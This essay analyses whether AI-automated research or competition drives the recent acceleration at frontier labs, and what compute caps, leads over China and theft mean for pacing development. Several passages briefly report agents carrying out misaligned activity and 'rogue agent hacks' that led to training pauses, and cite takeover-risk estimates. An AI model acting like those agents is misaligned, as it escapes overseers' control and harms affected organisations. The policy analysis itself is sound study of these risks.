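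Part of the gap between 2.5 and 10 arises because Kwa's figure covers only help with coding up to June, while Cotra's estimate covers all of AI's help in the autumn. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In the METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Cotra's 10 is how much AI must have helped if it caused the doubling, so it cannot be evidence that AI caused it.

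### Chips for experiments

Training compute is the computing power that goes into the models a company trains to use or sell. A company also needs chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR's estimate credits AI with acceleration that came from those chips.

Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

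Suppose AI makes researchers 4 times as productive. With the same chips, software progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). But researchers with four times as many ideas can use more chips to test them, so the company has good reason to quadruple its research compute too. That multiplies progress by about another 1.9 (4^0.45), for a total speed-up of 4 times. On a logarithmic scale, AI's labour accounts for 55% of this speed-up and the chips for 45%. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's labour and 36% to chips, leaving 20% for other causes.

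Tadepalli has no figures from Anthropic showing that research compute grew this much, and infers it from what a sensible company would do. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, mentions some support from METR's interviews. One researcher said they were now limited only by ideas and computing power, no longer by code. Another described trying ten ideas at once to see what worked.

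The argument is weaker if chips get more expensive as a company uses more of them. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them from training and paying customers. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would be 80% only if the cost of additional chips rose about 2.5-fold each time chip use doubled. A company might also be slow to reallocate its chips. For that delay to make AI's share 80%, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds very hard to believe.

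METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra chips nor the productivity gain, and the whole 80% is attributable to AI. If Anthropic had kept using AI but added no research chips, much of the acceleration would also have disappeared. The 44% is therefore compatible with a strong feedback loop, though the loop seems to have needed more chips to run as fast as it did.

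AI companies need money for those chips, and their revenue grew faster each year. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This faster growth could have accelerated progress, whereas steady growth would only have kept it at its old pace. The revenue figures are the best public evidence that money and chips drove the speed-up. However, they don't show how much of the money went to experiments, and customers paid more partly because the models had improved.

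Companies could supply the missing figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate their computing power. Several years of this data would show whether research compute grew faster after 2025 and, if so, whether the increase came before or after AI took on more of the work.

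### A larger model

Some observers think the apparent acceleration was largely a single jump. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a model family that outsiders believed to be larger than the company's Opus models. A larger model can score higher even if research has not sped up. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview, only about one point above the old trend.

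The internal scores are evidence against a jump with no acceleration. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well if scores jumped with Mythos and then rose at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR fitted a straight line, which makes part of that jump look like a steeper slope. On dprkay's reading, using Mythos internally sped up research, but only moderately.

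Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, has since given a reason to doubt that size explains so much. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the computing power behind Anthropic's models. He said the company used less than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and in many cases far less. Mythos Preview could be an exception, as one outside guess had put it at about 10^27 operations.

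机器之心 also describes charts that Anthropic published at almost the same time. They included three internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A jump in the spring would not by itself produce another in the autumn, so these results favour some lasting acceleration.

### Reasoning methods that arrived late

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, offers an explanation that needs neither AI researchers nor a larger model. The rough doubling of the frontier's pace when reasoning models appeared in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025 and then sped up by about the same factor.

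Nostalgebraist argues that if AI help had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has doubled its pace once. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough then.

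There is good evidence that a change in method can have an effect this large. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. These models brought a one-time jump in performance, then improved roughly 2 to 3 times as fast as other models.

This explanation also fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. But METR still attributed most of the current pace to AI, and it was well placed to notice a late switch to reasoning methods because it had access to Anthropic's figures on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each area. Readers can't see the grounds for METR's judgement, which makes it hard to know how far to trust it. The coming year may help, because catching up produces only a one-time speed-up. If Anthropic's pace keeps rising well beyond the pace OpenAI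 reached after 2024, late adoption will explain less and less of it.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second company released evidence on November 22, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code.

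In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year before the break and by about 17% a year after it. The standard laws relating loss to computing power would have predicted a slowdown.

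The sevenfold figure looks dramatic partly because there had been so little progress before. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI had improved its models in that period mostly through later stages of training.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that ordinary causes explain most of the break. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and fixed the problems around March 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the resulting model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had computing power that it could have used for pretraining but hadn't. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months after that model, which left enough time for a larger training run, since outsiders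 usually expect one to take three or four months. On this account, the gains in 2026 came from earlier work by human researchers. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks that anyone who credits AI should first rule it out.

That is a reasonable demand, but the loss data aren't enough to meet it because they show what happened to the models, not who or what improved them. If the explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare chips, whereas a feedback loop would keep it falling quickly.

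The break may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph comes from OpenAI's measurement method, and that OpenAI admits its sample was small. Models also divide text into tokens in different ways, which can distort comparisons if nobody corrects for it. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but doesn't rule it out.

Lower loss and higher capability don't always go together. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but broad measures of capability did not. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*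 (Techkoll, 2026), METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output, which could hide gains in the underlying model. They presented this as a hypothesis that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until someone tests it, the sevenfold figure does not establish a sevenfold speed-up in AI progress.

### Where better algorithms come from

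Anthropic published its loss curve two weeks after OpenAI. In the accompanying essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan has seen figures that outsiders have not. Together with McCandlish's disclosure, his statement is strong evidence that Anthropic did not get its recent gains mainly by using far more computing power for each model.

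This is not good evidence for the feedback explanation, because it covers several years, and people did nearly all the research for most of that time. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may be able to train each model cheaply and still need enormous numbers of chips to discover how to do so.

The term "algorithmic progress" can also include improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used at most 10^19 operations per model, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the proportions may be different at the frontier. If data matter nearly as much there,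 companies may be able to buy part of what looks like the result of clever research by paying people to collect, write and filter text.

Algorithms that work best with a lot of computing power, such as the transformer, also make it harder to separate the effect of better research from the effect of more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that measures the gain only at the larger scale will credit all of it to the algorithm, although most of it appeared because the company had more chips. Davidson thinks companies probably measure their progress every few months. Computing power grows much less in that time than in the example, so the error should be small. He asks companies to publish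 the data needed to check this.

Competition can lead companies to fund all of these things. Suppose a company doubles its researchers and its research chips because it fears a rival. By Tadepalli's formula, software progress becomes 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast without any help from AI. Someone who examined the company's models would correctly find that better algorithms caused the speed-up, but would be wrong to infer a feedback loop from that.

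At Anthropic, the evidence goes beyond the algorithms themselves. Researchers produce far more code than before, AI's contribution seems to have grown at about the same time as the speed-up, and METR, which has the best access of any outsider, attributes most of the speed-up to AI. AI was therefore probably the largest single cause of the company's acceleration by autumn 2026, though its share could be well under 80% if research chips are counted as a separate cause. For OpenAI, the published loss data fit a feedback loop and a backlog of human research about equally well. None of these measurements shows how much of the speed-up would have happened at either company without rivals.

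## Whether a developer without close rivals would go slower

The leading developers all have rivals, so we can't measure how they would behave without them and have to use a thought experiment instead. Suppose a single developer's AI already does most of its research, and nobody else can catch up for several years. The developer could run its feedback loop at full speed, or it could give the loop fewer chips and spend longer studying each new system. In the earlier invented example, the loop alone left researchers with either 8 or 16 months of practice, depending on which this developer would choose.

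### When another month is worth waiting for

A developer that weighs costs and benefits should wait another month before moving on if

g > c + k

Here g is how much a month of practice lowers the chance of disaster, c is what the developer loses by getting stronger AI a month later, and k is what it loses by giving rivals a month to catch up. All three are percentages of the value of success.

Practice presumably yields less as it goes on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g starts at 2% and halves every six months. If c is 0.5% and there are no rivals, the developer waits 12 months. If rivals add a k of 0.5%, it waits 6 months. If c is 2% or more, it doesn't wait even without rivals. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues sets c to zero, so a team without rivals takes every precaution.

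### Reasons to hurry that would remain

Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he feels the urgency personally. He would have this reason to hurry even if Anthropic were the only AI company in the world.

The medical case for haste is weaker if haste risks a disaster that would kill everyone. About 5 million of the more than 8 billion people alive die each month. Even if stronger AI would prevent all of those deaths, a month's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.06% of the population. If we simply count lives, waiting is therefore justified as long as another month of practice lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely, or expects little from practice, can still reasonably hurry. Carlsmith accepts that delay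 does real harm to people alive today, but thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would still hold back quite a lot.

Money would also remain a motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the pursuit of money eventually shapes any emerging technology, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public while promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. A company without rivals would still have shareholders who wanted that market. But it would have less to gain from each new model than a company that could also win customers from rivals, because the model would mostly replace sales of its own older ones.

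Investors may not object to every delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when the company announced on November 30 that it was postponing its next training run. This is weak evidence because it covers only one morning, and the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

Some people simply want to build the technology. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who works at Anthropic, describes the industry's explicit goal as building things smarter than humans, and a company can have that goal without competitors. Carlsmith also points out that a developer who doesn't believe in alignment risk may rush whatever anyone else does, and wouldn't want an agreement for everyone to slow down. For that developer, g is close to zero. Whether a developer without close rivals would go slower therefore depends on who the developer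 is.

A lone developer might also fear rivals who don't exist yet. Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026, Amodei thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. By September his view of the danger had changed and he favoured slowing down, although the autocracies were still there.

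In his November essay, Amodei still rejects stopping AI development entirely. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the first argument depends on rivals, and it would keep some force even if those states were five years behind. If he believes all three, a version of Anthropic without rivals would slow down further but probably wouldn't stop.

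### Reasons for caution that rivalry suppresses

Carlsmith gives an example of how a rival can make it safer to rush than to go slower. Suppose there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if a competitor does, and a 10% chance if both go slower. Rushing then lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the competitor is going to rush, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the competitor isn't. A developer without rivals faces only the choice between a 10% risk and a 50% risk.

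Carlsmith compares this situation to a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the others will. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it instead to the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by rushing whatever the others do. The difference matters because a company that trusted the others to slow down would join them in a stag hunt but take advantage of them in a prisoner's dilemma. A company could find out which game it is in by pausing alone and resuming if nobody followed, as Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*.

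Haste can also slow a developer down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. OpenAI also had to notify more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might avoid enough of these setbacks to be as fast as rushing. A developer without close rivals would have the same reason to be careful, and it would be freer to wait for the benefits.

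The closest thing to direct evidence is that OpenAI's testing time fell from six months for GPT-4, when few competitors had a comparable model, to days for o3, when more were close behind. But OpenAI also had less idea what to expect from GPT-4 than from most later models, and it had no strong feedback loop at the time. The comparison therefore suggests only that a company with a comfortable lead may use some of it for testing.

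### What company staff said in July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. By one early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

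The letter combines the two explanations of short practice time, the feedback loop and competition. The signatories warn that automated research could accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that rivals put strong pressure on companies and countries "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

Some signatories went further in comments that akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition seems to make the companies minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that safety gets momentary attention before everyone returns to the race. Saul Reynolds-Haertle, also of Anthropic, wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does."

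Other comments concern the feedback loop itself. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month, that this has significantly sped up the company's progress, and that he isn't sure where it tops out. He did not mention rivals. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find, and now half wishes they were harder to find.

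These statements are the best evidence that many people inside the companies would prefer a slower pace if others slowed too. They are weaker evidence about what a company without rivals would do. Signing required little, most employees did not sign, and blaming competitors is more comfortable than blaming one's own ambition or shareholders. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment, and those 70 may well be the most worried. Staff also don't set the pace by themselves, though several of the people who set it had signed.

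### A short lead is worth more when progress is fast

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote in his comment that recursive self-improvement could dramatically accelerate competitive pressure. Simple arithmetic supports him. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months gives the leader an advantage of

2^(L/D)

Capability here has to be something that can double, such as the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run.

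| Doubling time | 1-month lead | 2-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |

A two-month lead makes the leader's models twice as capable as its rivals' if capability doubles every two months, and four times as capable if it doubles every month. Faster doubling also increases the capability a leader gives up by waiting. A leader that pauses for a month to test a model gives up a factor of 1.4 in the first case and 2 in the second.

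This raises k in the earlier waiting rule. If a faster loop doubles k from 0.5% to 1% and nothing else changes, the developer with rivals waits 2.5 months instead of 6, while the developer without rivals still waits 12. The loop has made competition more harmful to practice, even though rivals are no more numerous or closer than before.

The argument depends on how much the advantage speeds up research. Four times as many AI researchers would make fewer than four times as many discoveries, because some work has to happen in sequence. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. By the same relation, a fourfold advantage would roughly double the speed.

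Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a small lead in models would bring military domination. He suggests that this argument overlooks manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. If these still limit a country's power, a six-month lead in AI software may be worth far less than the table suggests, and leaders have less reason to cut practice to protect it. But developers act on what they believe a lead is worth. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters."

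### Spending a lead on caution

A leader can also use its lead to slow down without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". A faster loop could help by widening the leader's margin, but whether it does depends on the follower.

Suppose the leader is 7 index points ahead of a follower, and both advance by 14 points a year, so the lead is 6 months. The leader then reaches a level at which its feedback loop doubles its pace to 28 points a year. When the follower reaches that level 6 months later, the gap has grown to 14 points. If the follower has no such loop and stays at 14 points a year, the lead is now 12 months, and the leader has twice as much time to spend on practice. If the follower's own loop also doubles its pace at that level, the lead is still 6 months.

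A wider gap in capability therefore gives the leader more time only if the follower can't run an equally fast loop, perhaps because it has fewer chips. But the same 6-month lead may be more useful than before. At 28 points a year, a five-point band lasts 2.1 months, and a leader that used its whole lead to stay in that band could extend this to 8.1 months. AI would also be able to do more safety research in each of those months.

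However, the leader can use those months only once. If it uses four of them in one band, it has two left for all the later bands unless it pulls ahead again. Carlsmith adds that if every company races to build a lead to use on safety later, none may end up with much of a lead. Mowshowitz doubts that leaders will often be willing to use their whole lead.

### How far ahead the United States is

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) estimates that the United States leads China by about 4 to 8 months in raw capability, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These figures suggest that the United States could slow down for some time without losing its lead.

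The halt would lengthen the lead because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese developers use algorithms discovered in the United States, and they use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If a gap of 4 to 8 months would take a year to close without new American models, Chinese progress would run at a third to two thirds of its current speed. *America First* also considers it plausible that pacing American models would slow open models elsewhere, but it relies on one researcher's rough estimate and notes that public releases could slow without progress inside the companies slowing much.

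Public scores support the range. A commenter in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on Epoch AI's index in October 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro first passed that score six months earlier. How long China will take to catch up from here is less certain. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, 12 points above Kimi. China would need about ten months to close that gap at 14 points a year, but only five at 28. Unreleased models on either side could change both figures.

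Abu Baker concludes that a one-month slowdown would not put the American lead at risk and would need only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to coordinate. The leading American companies are much closer to one another than to China, so the national lead of 4 to 8 months doesn't already make them cautious. Any one of them that spent four months on extra practice would stay ahead of China but lose its place to an American rival. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, expects coordination between American companies to be feasible and perhaps straightforward, and worries more about an arms race with China.

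The AI Futures Project thinks an extra year, used well, would substantially reduce the risk. In an illustrative example, going from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 1.5 years at full speed and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation lowers that chance to about 40%, which is still a terrible risk, while the United States stays ahead of China. The project also expects that slowing development only in the United States would add at most a year or so, since China would eventually catch up.

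### Nine times the computing power

Parrack argues that America's real advantage over China is computing power rather than a few months of research. He estimates the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gave a ratio of 10 to 1 in November 2025. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American and Chinese shares at 77% and 12%, or about 6 to 1.

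The United States divides its chips among several companies, so Parrack puts a leading American company's computing power at only about 3.5 times that of its Chinese counterpart. If their models are equally good, the American company can do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could match the Chinese company's research with about 29% of its chips. If it used 57% of its chips for research, twice as many as its rival, it would by the same relation do research about 1.4 times as fast. The rest could go to safety, security and customers.

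If this is right, the feedback loop helps a careful leader. The more of the research AI does, the more research capacity depends on chips, and the harder it is for a country with fewer chips to keep up. The leader's extra chips would also let it run far more AI workers than China even if Chinese models became just as good. Losing its lead in model quality would then be less of a disaster, which lowers k.

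Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States cannot. The strength of this objection depends on how American chips are divided among companies. If the leading American company had a fifth of them, it would still have 1.8 times as many as all of China, but its advantage would be about half as large as before. If it had less than a ninth, a single Chinese project could have more chips than it did.

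Another objection is that export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China, could fail during a slowdown. China would then be buying the advanced chips that the argument assumes it lacks, while the United States was using fewer of its own for research. Kyle Chan's written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026 illustrates the current spending gap. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four large American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But he calls the American advantage decisive only if computing power and the race to general AI are all that matter.

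Parrack also asks what happens if the United States loses its lead by accident. The AI Futures Project answers that the country could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. American officials would have to notice in time, though. If capability doubles every month and they learn of a Chinese breakthrough three months late, the rival is already eight times as capable as it was at the breakthrough. The faster the loop, the less a leader can safely rely on catching up again, and the larger the reserve it will want to keep.

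### Theft and distillation

Theft could end a lead in a day. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or copy the leader's algorithms. He cites a 2024 RAND report that found the leading companies were not on track to protect themselves against attacks by a state. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, describes how a cybersecurity start-up broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. He argues that the theft of an automated researcher would erase the American lead just when the companies needed that lead for safety work.

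A leading developer can increase its expected lead by slowing down to improve security. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is 6 months ahead and a rival has a 50% chance of stealing its best model, which would erase the lead. Its expected lead is then 3 months. If it spends 2 months improving its security instead of its model, and this cuts the chance of theft to 10%, it has a 90% chance of keeping a 4-month lead, so its expected lead is 3.6 months. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks that slowing capabilities work while rapidly improving security might leave the United States further ahead once AI becomes superhuman.

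Distillation is slower than theft, but the leader makes it possible whenever it sells access to a model. Followers can learn from each release, so a leader that moves faster also speeds them up. A lead lasts longer if companies can block distillation. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in blocking it, argues that the United States should disrupt distillation and tighten export controls. It thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its advantage in chips.

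### What ties the two causes together

Competition and the feedback loop would be nearly independent if the leading developer chose its pace without regard to other developers. A company would run the loop at full speed, with or without rivals, if it denied the danger, wanted AI's benefits at almost any risk, or had investors who insisted on speed. The loop would also do little to intensify competition if a lead in AI brought only a temporary gain in sales, because a company that lost two months could then recover.

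Competition and the feedback loop are closely linked if a developer would like to wait but has a rival close behind, and both expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage. The loop then makes the developer lose more ground with each month of delay, and the fear of losing makes it put more chips into the loop. Ending the rivalry would slow the loop as well. Statements by their leaders and staff suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to this case than to one where the two causes are independent, although neither has had to show that it would give up profits to wait when it had no close rival.

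American companies are under less pressure from China than from each other. China is months behind, has far fewer chips and gets much of its progress from American models, so American companies could jointly slow down for a few months without being overtaken. That would change if China stole an AI system that could do AI research by itself. China's chips would still limit its speed, but American companies would lose the time they had been counting on for practice.

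## Whether slowing the race would also slow the feedback loop

The claim that a slower race would undo only the effects of competition rests on a short argument:

1. If competition eases, researchers get back the practice time that competition took.
2. The speed of the feedback loop depends on technology, not on rivalry.
3. Easing competition therefore does nothing about the practice time that the loop takes.

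The conclusion follows from the premises if "easing competition" means only that developers feel less pressure to hurry. But "slowing the race" can also mean an agreement about how developers may do their research, and such an agreement could affect the feedback loop directly.

### What slowing the race can mean

In the narrowest sense, the race slows when developers have less motive to hurry, for example because two rivals merge, one pulls far ahead, or each comes to trust that the others won't rush. These changes don't require anyone to use fewer chips or older models, so they don't in themselves slow the feedback loop, though a developer might then choose to slow its own loop.

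Developers can also agree to limit the inputs to research, or a government can require them to. A compute cap, for example, limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to capabilities research. The feedback loop needs computing power, so a cap slows it whatever the developers' motives are.

Another kind of agreement sets a waiting period, a fixed time during which a developer may not use a newly trained model for capabilities research. This delays the point at which better AI starts to produce still better AI.

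Anthropic's public proposals mostly concern limits rather than motives. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company argued in June 2026 that developers should build a way to slow or pause together if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. The feedback loop would then be the reason to slow or pause. In November, Amodei listed five principles for legislation, with a speed limit on self-improvement and the pacing of the frontier in general as separate items.

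### Whether the lost practice time comes back

Easing competition restores practice time only if developers then slow down, and some would still hurry for money or medical discoveries. It also can't undo all of the race's effects. A company that bought twice as many chips to beat a rival still owns them after the rival gives up. It will probably keep using them, because idle chips earn nothing. It will also keep the algorithms it discovered while racing.

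Companies have also slowed down while still competing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it disclosed in late July. One other leading developer had already revealed such a pause. These companies could evidently still spend some time on caution despite competition, so ending competition would add less time for caution than one might expect.

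Researchers also need enough staff and chips to use the extra months for practice. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the extra chips for safety come from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If they come from capabilities research, new capabilities arrive later and safety researchers have longer to prepare.

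In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. Moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research does at most one percentage point better. If this held generally, delay would add almost nothing to a well-funded safety programme. But the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so its results are weak evidence about long slowdowns. It also assumes that more chips produce more safety knowledge, which people who think alignment needs decades of sequential work would dispute.

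The first premise is therefore only partly right. Researchers would probably recover only some of the time lost to competition, and a strong feedback loop would leave them with even less.

### What technology settles and what developers choose

The technology determines how much progress a given amount of research yields. If good ideas are running out, an agreement between companies won't make them easier to find. But developers choose how much research to do, and how many chips and which models to use for it.

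In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a compute cap on behalf of the AI Futures Project. They point out that any measure that slows AI development must either cut one of the inputs or make developers use them less efficiently. The inputs are computing power for training and experiments, and human or AI labour. A rule against AI that reasons in a form people can't read, for example, would deliberately make development less efficient.

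Rivalry can affect all of these inputs, and it can lead a company to start using a new model before anyone has studied it. Tadepalli attributes a large part of Anthropic's speed-up to research chips and concludes that this is a reason for rules that restrict those chips. The loop's speed would be independent of rivalry only if rivalry had no effect on the inputs, or if the inputs had little effect on the loop.

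### A tenfold cut in research chips

In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, the simulation behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts, a company cuts its research computing to a tenth, with equal proportional cuts for experiments, AI researchers and the training of new models. In the median case, progress becomes about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. A band that would have lasted 2 months then lasts about 12, with an interval of 7 to 16.

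The comparison is with a company that keeps all its chips but adds no more. Real companies keep adding chips, so a tenfold cut would put a company even further behind one that was free to grow.

The slowdown is less than tenfold because the cut reduces the chips a company can use from now on, not the work it has already done. In the model, effective compute grows as

dE/dt = T × S

E is the total effective compute behind the company's best model, T is the computing power it devotes to training, and S is the efficiency of its software. The rate of progress is the growth rate of E, which equals T × S / E.

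When T falls tenfold, the rate of progress at first falls tenfold too. But the company keeps its best model, so E doesn't shrink, and research keeps improving S. S then grows faster than E, and the rate of progress rises until the two grow equally fast. From then on, capabilities improve only as fast as the software does, so the lasting slowdown depends on how much the cut slows software progress.

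The cut slows software in two ways. The company does less research, though more than a tenth as much as before, because experiments are not the only input. It also has less hardware, so it needs better software to reach any given capability level. By the time it gets there, it has used up more of the easy improvements, and the next ones are harder to find. If research effort falls by a factor of k, the combined effect is

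slowdown = (10 × k^r)^(1/(1 + r))

where r is the returns to software research. If k is 3.6 and r is 1, progress is √(10 × 3.6) = 6 times slower. These values are only an illustration that happens to match the median. With the same k, the slowdown is 5.1 times if r is 2 and 7.1 times if r is 0.5.

The limiting cases make sense. If r is close to zero, extra research hardly improves the software, so the company has about the same software at each level with or without the cut. Progress is 10 times slower because the company has a tenth of the hardware. If r is very large, improvements don't get harder to find, and the slowdown is k, the fall in research effort.

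Two simpler calculations give wrong answers. One assumes the cut also removes nine tenths of the computing the company has already done. This exaggerates the slowdown, because the company's best model would become far weaker overnight. The other leaves past computing alone but multiplies it by every new software improvement, as though better algorithms automatically upgraded models trained years ago. The cut then seems to slow progress by only about half or less.

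The estimate of 6 depends mainly on how fast software is improving now, which is uncertain, and on how much research effort requires chips for experiments, which the forecasters estimated by polling AI researchers. The timing of the cut matters less because, at the median settings, the slowdown ranges only from 5.2 to about 6 depending on the capability level at which the cut happens. The model also treats all AI progress as one continuous training run. If companies sometimes have to restart training from scratch, a tenfold cut would probably slow them more than the model estimates.

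If these results are even roughly right, the loop's speed depends partly on how many chips companies use for research. With the values used above, cutting research chips by a factor of x slows progress by a factor of about x^0.78. If a company doubled its research chips because of a rival and later gave up the added chips, its progress would slow by a factor of about 1.7.

### Compute caps

Larsen and Dean give an example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The company would mostly use the freed chips to serve customers, so it could earn money from them.

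The compute-cut formula gives a similar answer. Going from 64% to 15% is a 4.3-fold cut, which would make progress about 3.1 times slower. A six-month takeoff would instead last about a year and a half.

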